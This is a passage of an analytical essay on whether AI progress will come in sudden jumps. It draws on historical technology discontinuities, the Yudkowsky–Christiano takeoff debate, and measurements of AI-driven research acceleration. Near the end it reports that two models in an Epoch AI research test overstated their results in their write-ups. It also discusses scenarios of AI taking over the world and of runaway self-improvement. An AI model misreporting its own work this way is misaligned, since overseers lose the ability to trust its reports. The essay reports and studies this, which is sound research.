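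The contrast is probably real, but the numbers exaggerate it. Six performance trends are very few. If 39 per cent of all such trends contained a jump of a century, a sample of six would still contain none about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

The trends also overlap. Four of them track the world's tallest structures, listed in different ways, and have five to eight jumps each. Two measures of British warships add another 17, so ships and tall structures account for at least 37 of the 88 jumps. Assuming that growth in ship size was accelerating removes the warship jumps, and accelerating growth fits the data better than steady growth does.

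Grace noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump suggests that more fast progress may follow, as it did for superconductors.

Important inventions did not always cause jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of syphilis deaths in the United States, which were already falling fast before doctors could use it widely. The older drug seems to have worked nearly as well on patients who took it, but it was much more unpleasant. Neither of the AI trends, image recognition and chess, contained a jump of ten years' progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

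### What caused the ten clear jumps

Grace describes the circumstances of each event but leaves open whether jumps come more from insights or from pushing known methods further. The last column of this table is a judgement based on those descriptions.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unusual spending |
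| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Unusual spending |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Threshold |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Threshold |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual spending |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New idea, perhaps |
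| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New idea |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Threshold |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Critical temperature | 140 | New idea |

Four of the ten were threshold effects. The telegraph already worked on land, but it could not affect the Atlantic record until a cable crossed the ocean. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. That cable failed after about a month. The next one came eight years later, mostly because its backers struggled to find support. It counted as a second jump because the first cable's brief success had barely changed the long-run trend.

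Unusual spending explains three more cases. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles into the air so that the German army could bombard Paris from 75 miles away. It was inaccurate, its barrel wore out quickly and its shells carried little explosive. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The pyramid is a less certain case, because it was also Egypt's earliest colossal stone building and its builders may have needed new methods.

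That leaves three jumps to credit to new ideas, and the George Washington Bridge in New York is a doubtful case. It was unusually thin for its length because its designers relied on a new theory of how bridges carry loads. But it also crossed an exceptionally valuable stretch of water, and Grace is not sure why its span was so long. The bomb needed an enormous budget as well as the discovery of fission. Only the superconductor owed its jump almost entirely to an idea. By Grace's rough count, the twentieth century had about 70 comparably important scientific discoveries, so most of them may have caused no large jump, although AI Impacts did not check what followed each one.

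A different way of choosing cases gives a lower rate. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not selecting for discontinuities, and judged each one mainly by reading its Wikipedia article. Nineteen seemed to have a discontinuity, thirteen might have had one and eighteen probably did not. Twelve of the nineteen discontinuities were big, including those in printing, aviation and radar. Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

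There is a partial check on that guess. AI Impacts had measured eight of the same technologies. Sempere thought seven of them might have had big jumps, and the measurements confirmed three. Applied to all twelve, that rate gives

12 × 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 5 of the 50, or about 10 per cent

This is much less than the 32 per cent of AI Impacts' trends that contained a clear jump of over a century, as expected from a sample not chosen for jumps. But Wikipedia entries range from condoms to the whole of robotics, and a broad field has more chances to contain a jump. Sempere also thinks that AI Impacts' standard is too strict, because it excludes the printing press. In AI Impacts' data, printing had a clearer effect on the pace of growth, as the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

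### Datasets and algorithms

Wissner-Gross's argument that AI breakthroughs follow datasets rests on a much smaller sample. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he takes six famous successes and compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset:

| Success | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
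| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18 | under 3 |

Wissner-Gross infers that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already exist in old papers. The first inference fits what happened in image recognition, but the averages are weak evidence for it.

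All six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992, so the lag grows almost automatically with the date of the success, from 10 years in 1994 to more than 20 in the 2010s. The clustering of dates could mean that the 1980s produced a stock of good methods that became useful once later data were available. It could also reflect a habit of tracing each system back to a well-known ancestor.

Five of the six successes, all but Deep Blue, used "a variant" of an older algorithm, and the variant may be what mattered. GoogLeNet came 25 years after the convolutional network, but only two years after dropout, which AlexNet had probably needed. If GoogLeNet's algorithm is dated from dropout, it was newer than the photographs used to train it. Reasoning models can also be dated in two ways, as coming two years after STaR or 32 years after the 1992 learning rule from which GRPO descends.

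Wissner-Gross dates the data by its newest version. Watson's documents count as a year old because their collectors had updated them the year before, although Wikipedia, one of the main sources, had existed since 2001. Google collected its web pages in the year it used them, as anyone building such a system would. Dating algorithms by their oldest ancestor and data by its latest update would produce short lags for data even if data had never limited progress.

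The comparison leaves out computing power. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million chess positions a second on specially built chips, and a list of the newest hardware in each system would probably show lags as short as those for data. The comparison also includes only successes, so a dataset that sits unused for years never enters the sample. Chollet's ARC puzzles had been public for five years before o3 did well on them.

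Before the transformer existed, Wissner-Gross also suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to write long compositions at a human level and pass standard exams within a few years, given the right text. Machines did learn to do both from large collections of text, but this also required a new design and vastly more compute.

### Algorithms in textbooks

An algorithm is about as close as one can get to a pure idea, since it consists only of written instructions. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) describes how Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT traced the improvement of algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. A family had eight algorithms on average, only a couple of which improved its efficiency. For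 large problems, 43 per cent of families improved at least as fast as computer hardware did under Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years.

Hardware improved smoothly, while algorithms improved in steps, usually large and rare. The largest steps came when a family of algorithms moved from exponential to polynomial time. Trying every combination of a lock takes exponential time. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, but one with fifty dials has 10⁵⁰, more than any computer could ever try. The work in a polynomial method grows far more slowly. If it grew with the cube of the number of dials, fifty dials would take 125,000 steps.

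A conference version of the study, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, covers 128 families and shows how uneven the gains were. Just under half of the families hardly improved at all, while 13 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. The problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest total shows how much one idea can do. For a list of a million numbers, a method by Ulf Grenander cut the work a millionfold compared with trying every stretch. Under Moore's law, hardware takes about forty years to do the same:

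log₂(1,000,000) × 2 ≈ 40

For a list of a thousand numbers, the same idea saves only a factor of a thousand, or twenty years of hardware progress. The benefit of many algorithms grows with the size of the problem, much as the transformer's lead grew with compute. The share of algorithm families that improved faster than hardware was 17 per cent at a problem size of a thousand and 45 per cent at a billion. A good idea can therefore help little until people have enough data.

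The study's sample suits the question of insight better than most, because Sherry and Thompson took the families from textbooks without regard to jumps. But it excludes methods that give approximate answers, and therefore most of modern AI. The study also measures the work an algorithm needs in the worst case, and programmers never use some of the methods that are fastest on paper because the overheads are too large. Sherry and Thompson found little sign of this problem in the 62 per cent of families they could check.

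In the 1970s, researchers improved 30 per cent of the families then known, but they improved a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that people may have found the easy improvements first, which would resemble the burst and stall in superconductors.

### How often people find the same thing

If several people had the same idea independently at about the same time, the idea may have been less scarce than it looks. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples of independent discovery. Robert Merton had collected 261 by 1961, and remarked that people had been independently discovering the pattern itself since the early nineteenth century. Kelly (2010) draws the strong conclusion from such cases that if history could be replayed, very similar inventions should appear in a very similar order.

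As Clancy points out, lists of examples show that independent discovery is possible but not how common it is, because nobody counted the discoveries that had only one finder. Measuring how common it is requires starting from a list of discoveries compiled for another purpose.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had been working on each one. In 105 cases, somebody else had described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 of those cases, or 38 per cent of all the inventions, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. That share hardly varied between decades or kinds of invention. It falls well short of Lemley's claim that nearly all significant technologies had several inventors at almost the same time.

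Scientists are scooped far less often than that on any one project. Besides the 2.9 per cent found for proteins, Clancy reports a study of evolutionary medicine in which 5.6 per cent of new technical terms were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so the true rate is probably lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office ruled on only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02 per cent of the successful applications from roughly the same period.

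Small risks add up over a career. In the 1966 survey, 63 per cent of scientists said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. A scientist who runs a 2.5 per cent risk on each of 40 projects has about that chance:

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Potter's figure is much higher partly because it covers important inventions, and important problems attract more competitors. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, and papers on proteins that two teams solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Potter also uses a looser standard, which includes near-successes and attempts made decades apart, such as the more than 30 reaping machines that British inventors tried to build between 1786 and 1831. Independence is also hard to prove. Potter left out Thomas Hancock's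 vulcanised rubber because Hancock had examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

When several people independently succeed at about the same time, that is good evidence that no one person was indispensable. It is much weaker evidence that an ingredient had been missing, because they may instead have shared new knowledge. For example, the groups that found extra neutrons from uranium in March 1939 had all just read about fission. Several groups can also succeed years after the ingredients became available. Physicists in Kagoshima and Zurich both reported signs of high-temperature superconductivity in oxides in the mid-1980s, although a suitable material had existed in Moscow since 1979.

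Failed attempts can be more informative than cases where several inventors succeeded. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs built a working one, but the materials of the time were almost certainly not good enough to make it. For 33 of the 190 inventions Potter surveyed, others had a workable idea or made a serious attempt but never came close to succeeding. These cases are good places to look for a missing ingredient, although some of the inventors may have lacked money or a second idea instead.

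Even for a famous problem, the lack of a second discoverer is hard to interpret, because the people most able to find a result independently usually stop looking once it is public. No one will learn, for example, how long the Riemann hypothesis would have remained open without Alpöge and Claude.

Politics has occasionally kept scientists from hearing of each other's results. Clancy describes how research on the two sides of the First World War diverged while scientists could not read the other side's journals or attend its conferences. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by one problem for 20 years. When contact resumed around 1990, he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on it.

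This comes close to the first half of the counterfactual test. Americans had the training and the time, and for some problems they had lacked only the idea. American mathematicians began citing Soviet papers much more often, but their total output and the citations to it changed little, perhaps because the most important ideas had already reached the United States or Americans had found them independently.

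## What the cases imply for forecasting sudden jumps in AI

People who expect a sudden jump in AI often rely on the evolution of human intelligence, a case that no survey of inventions covers. Their critics point to the history of technology, where perhaps one technology in ten has had a clear jump of a century or more. Both sides use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The economy now takes about 25 years to double, so even in a slow takeoff it would grow about six times faster than today. In a fast takeoff, AI would transform the world before its effects appeared in economic growth.

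### From chimpanzees to humans

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of an online debate, Yudkowsky argues from human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip stone tools, make water pouches and outwit one another. The same kind of brain could later build nuclear power plants, which requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor needed. Because evolution adds a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's can open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI researchers could come across a similar change.

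Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds a comparison of brain sizes. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to what the animals could do, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The blog also tries to put a time on the jump. Seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research, then 66 years old, moved in proportion, the same step would take

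7 ÷ 500 × 66 ≈ 0.9 years

The blog admits that this comparison is forced, since nothing suggests that the two histories run at matching speeds.

Yudkowsky also argues that having most of the parts does not give most of the effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10 per cent of our impact. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needed might be of little use.

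The historical cases support only part of this. The Chicago reactor's reaction did become self-sustaining when k passed 1. But a working combination can also be weak at first. The Wright Flyer flew 852 feet, and it took another sixteen years for an aeroplane to cross the Atlantic faster than a ship. The atomic bomb was very powerful from the start, but it came after years of factory building that would have been obvious to the people running the project.

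Part of the argument for sudden jumps in AI does not require a new idea. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, so the sudden change comes from crossing a threshold, and people who tracked the right measure would see it coming. Yudkowsky expects that nobody will know the right measure in time.

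### A learning method nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a case in 2025 that depends less on the history of evolution. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units that look much alike whether they handle sight, speech or planning. He infers that they all run one general learning method. The instructions for the brain must also fit into the genome, which is small. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about how the cortex works. If Byrnes is right, the human brain uses a powerful learning method, and AI is insight-limited because nobody can specify it.

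Byrnes expects the method to need very little computing power. He thinks AI of the new kind could reach human level with a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, on something like one gaming graphics card. He guesses that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to one that outperforms people at nearly everything would take at most 30 person-years of research, and perhaps almost none. That could take anywhere from a few days to two years.

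These figures come from his own interpretation of what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that would confirm them. He also expected language models to remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming tool, and never to work as independent researchers. Claude's August result on the Riemann zeros fits that prediction poorly, but it does not settle whether the brain uses a far more efficient method.

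### Would a valuable idea stay hidden?

Christiano accepts that the chimpanzee comparison is awkward for him, but thinks it shows what happens when nobody is trying, since evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology. Their brains may therefore have had unused potential for these skills, an overhang that small changes could release once selection began to favour them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales rise sharply when it finally does. A company that cares about money would not leave such an opportunity alone for years.

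AI companies care a great deal about usefulness, so Christiano argues that if general ability is valuable, their designers will accept a slow, expensive and unreliable version of it as soon as they can get one. Similarly, he argues that if somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable AI that would still transform it, and made enormous profits for those six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

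The copper oxides are an obvious counterexample, since chemists made them years before anyone tested them for superconductivity. But few people were looking for superconductors among oxides. Researchers have been looking much harder for better ways to train AI, and several groups built reasoning models within months of one another.

In 2021, Christiano also forecast that coding assistants would start out poor and improve in small steps until they greatly sped up programming, well before AI changed everything else. Coding has broadly gone this way, since METR's time horizons have risen fast but without a very large jump.

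Yudkowsky does not think such evidence counts against his view. He says people can always look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one, even after a sudden jump. That is a fair point about hindsight, but it also makes his view hard to test. When Christiano pressed him for predictions, he replied that his confident claims were about what happens once AI is well past human level. A decade of smooth progress before then would be compatible with both his view and Christiano's.

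Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies have rarely waited many years for a single idea. His examples of ideas that did wait include the wheeled suitcase, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. In 2025 he added the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven despite a million-dollar prize. He said he did not know whether billions of dollars from companies would have settled it. The example now somewhat supports Christiano's view, because the proof came little more than a year later, soon after companies began applying large amounts of computing power to mathematics.

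Byrnes has a stronger reply, that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle to slow it. Christiano's side can argue that companies will supply any one ingredient, such as speed, size or the number of copies running, early enough that it will not cause a jump. But they cannot argue this for every ingredient, because then nothing would slow progress down. The obstacle would have to let an AI do impressive work but keep it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of effort, and Byrnes cannot think of one.

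One critic proposed that the obstacle is efficiency, because the first version of a new method might use a thousand times more computing power than a brain does and researchers would need time to improve it. The critic estimated from Go programs that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human takes roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. Training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, so developers already using the largest computers would need about two and a half to four years to get that much more. But if the first version ran on a few graphics processors, developers could find 300 times more compute in existing data centres within weeks. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the available compute the first successful system uses. AlexNet used only two graphics processors, which left plenty of room to scale up, but image recognition still took years to reach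 human accuracy.

### A simple model of jumps

Much of this argument is about two quantities, how likely a major idea is in any year and how far it would move AI forward. Multiplying them gives the average yearly contribution of such ideas:

average contribution = yearly chance of a major idea × size of the jump

The size depends on the overhang. We can express it as the number of years that growth in compute would take to deliver the same improvement:

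years = ln(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)

If every developer had adopted the transformer immediately, the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2017 would have been worth

ln 77 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 3 years

Because of the logarithms, much larger gains add only a few years:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Years of growth in compute |
|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 1 |
| 77-fold | 3 |
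| 352-fold | 4 |
| 1.7 million-fold | 10 |

An idea would need a gain of over a million-fold to count as a substantial discontinuity.

Waiting longer for an idea makes the jump larger, but only slowly. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If nobody had thought of the transformer until developers were using 50 times more compute, almost three years later, its gain on arrival would have been about 352-fold, and the jump would have been only about one year larger. By the same reasoning, the transformer would have had to stay undiscovered for another 18 years or so to cause a ten-year jump.

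The yearly chance is much harder to estimate. Language models had one idea of the transformer's size between 2012 and 2023, which suggests roughly 10 per cent a year, although a single event is compatible with a wide range of rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a ten-year jump has a chance of 1 per cent a year:

| Size of jump | Chance per year | Chance within ten years | Average contribution per year |
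|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 65% | 0.3 years |
| 10 years | 1% | 10% | 0.1 years |

On these numbers, the smaller jumps contribute more to average progress, but someone preparing for a dangerous surprise might reasonably worry more about the larger one. The average of 0.3 years also doesn't show how uneven progress would be. Most years would bring no such idea, and an occasional year would bring three years' worth of progress.

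The same arithmetic shows how unusual Byrnes's idea would be. He expects human-level AI from a thousand times less compute than GPT-4 used in 2022. If the largest training runs have since grown 4.2-fold a year and still fall short of his standard, then the gain over current methods is at least

1,000 × 4.2⁴ ≈ 310,000-fold

That equals nearly nine years of growth in compute, and the gain is about 4,000 times the transformer's. No method in the history of language models has produced a gain close to that size, but that history includes only methods people have found, and Byrnes's claim is about an undiscovered one.

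### What the model leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. With the lower figure, and compute growing 4.2-fold a year, total progress is equivalent to about 12.6 times more compute each year. Against that faster baseline, the transformer's jump shrinks from three years of progress to 1.7, and a ten-year jump would need a gain of about a hundred billion-fold. This calculation overcorrects because the estimates of past algorithmic progress already include the transformer.

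Conversely, the same idea is worth more years of progress when ingredients grow more slowly. If compute only doubled each year, a 77-fold gain would equal more than six years of growth. Growth could slow because of local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, or because power or money runs short.

The model also assumes that everybody adopts an idea at once. But rivals took about a year to adopt the transformer, and developers then spent years tuning it. If the gains from an idea worth three years of usual progress arrive evenly over three years, progress runs at twice its usual speed for that period and there is no jump. Forecasters would see the trend steepen but might not know why.

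Thresholds can make a modest jump in compute look large in practice. In a 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson's best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times more "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better algorithms, to go from doing 20 per cent of people's cognitive tasks to doing all of them. On a logarithmic scale, a 77-fold gain covers almost half of that gap at once. If the true gap were much smaller, a single idea like the transformer could close most of it.

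METR's time horizons give a similar picture. Their long-run doubling time is 196 days, so a jump of 1.7 years would lengthen a model's horizon about ninefold:

2^(1.7 × 365 ÷ 196) ≈ 9

A model that could complete one-hour tasks half the time would then complete nine-hour tasks half the time. An employer might find that a model that once needed a new instruction every hour could suddenly work through the day. The jump would still be far below AI Impacts' standard for a substantial discontinuity.

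### Ideas that look small in small trials

Running the transformer's lead backwards from the compute of 2017 gives a rough idea of what smaller laboratories would have measured:

| Compute used in the trial | Transformer's lead over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| As much as developers used in 2017 | 77-fold |
| 100 times less | 13-fold |
| 10,000 times less | 2.3-fold |

A twofold lead is easy to miss, so a better test is to repeat the comparison at several sizes and see whether the lead grows. In this example, a lead that rises from 2.3-fold to 13-fold as compute grows a hundredfold is a much stronger sign than either number alone. The test can mislead, because the lead may stop growing at a scale nobody has tried.

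Anybody could think of such an idea, but a group with a lot of compute has the best chance of noticing that it matters. Several large companies could then recognise its importance at about the same time, which would look like a multiple discovery even if the idea had come from one small laboratory.

A published idea that works best at large scale gives outsiders some warning of a sudden jump, because its users need time, money and data centres to get the full benefit. If a company found such an idea and kept it secret, outsiders might learn of it only when a new model did surprisingly well.

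Byrnes fears that an idea could make it possible to train powerful AI on small computers. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do so, and there would be no large construction projects to watch. Once published, the recipe could spread to other groups as quickly as the recipe for copper-oxide superconductors spread among physicists.

Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show what scale-dependence could mean for a sudden burst of ideas. Usually, researchers treat an AI's ability C as the product of the quality of its algorithms A and its training compute T:

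C = A × T

Here better algorithms always help, even if compute stays fixed. In an extreme version of scale-dependence, algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them:

C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose A and T (compute) are both 100, so C is 10,000. If research raises A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, C does not change. If T then also reaches 1,000, C rises to a million. Until compute increases, the new ideas would be an unused stock, the reverse of the usual overhang.

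The economists do not claim that AI works exactly like this. They add that researchers might find better ways to use small training runs if compute stopped growing, so the past may be a poor guide to how far ideas alone could take AI.

### When AI supplies the ideas

So far, the yearly chance of a major idea has been a fixed number. It would rise if AI could do the research itself, and the size of later jumps could change too. In the 2021 debate, Christiano described how this might happen gradually. At some point AI makes the whole field twice as productive. Six months later it doubles productivity again, then three months after that, and so on. In the first six months, a field working at double speed makes a year of progress at the old rate. In the next three months, it works at four times the old speed and makes another year of progress. Ten such stages would deliver ten years of progress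 in just under twelve months:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … ≈ 12 months

No single idea would cause this, and research would speed up in steady steps, but someone who checked once a year would see a substantial discontinuity. By the tenth stage, however, research would have to run about 1,000 times faster than at the start. Experiments would probably slow it down long before then, because a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

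Yudkowsky expects a much sharper change. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently when its neutron multiplication factor is 1.001 than when it is 0.999. Christiano replies that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answers that "before" could mean five days before, not five years.

Cunningham and colleagues try to locate this threshold. They ask when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

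return to research × extra research per unit of AI ability × extra ability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 has raised the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each point would therefore have to make research at least

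1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15 per cent

more productive. One point is the difference between two successive models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's employees later reported that Claude made them about four times more productive. Spread over the 16 points, that comes to

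ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 per cent per point

The economists think the employees' estimate is too high, so the true figure is probably below 9 per cent, though it appears to be rising. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

That conclusion is sensitive to the first number. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their generous estimate of the actual figure. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The data are too poor to show which side of the threshold the field is on.

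Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step to 5 units lowers the total from 100 to 55, but even eliminating it would leave the total at 50 until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to move in spurts of this kind.

In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers compete in a public contest. Each 1 per cent speed-up took people roughly $2,500 worth of work. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that they quickly found the easy improvements and then had trouble finding more. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are preliminary.

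In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can come up with a major idea. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found but neither model had seen, and gave each thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

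This result counts against the simplest reading of the Riemann proof, that an AI can find whatever it can test. A training method is easy to test in principle, by training a model with it and measuring the loss. But each test uses compute and takes time, and a noisy result may not show whether an idea is worth pursuing, whereas Lean can check a step of a proof almost immediately and without error. The models' budgets may also have been too small, because a few thousand dollars is tiny compared with what companies spend on research.

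METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

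This doubling matches what Christiano's story predicts for its first stage, at least on tasks of this kind. It came sooner than many forecasters would have guessed. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Tripling is a bigger change than doubling, and effective compute is a different measure from performance on well-specified tasks, but a doubling at one leading company within 15 months makes those odds look low.

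The results from METR and Epoch AI are compatible if AI mostly speeds up tasks such as writing code, running experiments and trying variations, while people still supply most of the ideas. Progress would then be faster without becoming self-sustaining, and the next idea as important as the transformer could still depend on a person. Forecasters should not be too confident in this view, since Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 until the day it appeared.

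Epoch AI could learn more by repeating its test with increasingly large budgets and a new human method that the models had not seen. If the models achieved a growing share of that method's gain as spending rose, companies could use compute to produce ideas for training AI, and the rate at which major ideas arrived would become ingredient-limited. If the share levelled off, as the agents' gains did in METR's experiment, more compute alone would not replace the people who have the ideas.
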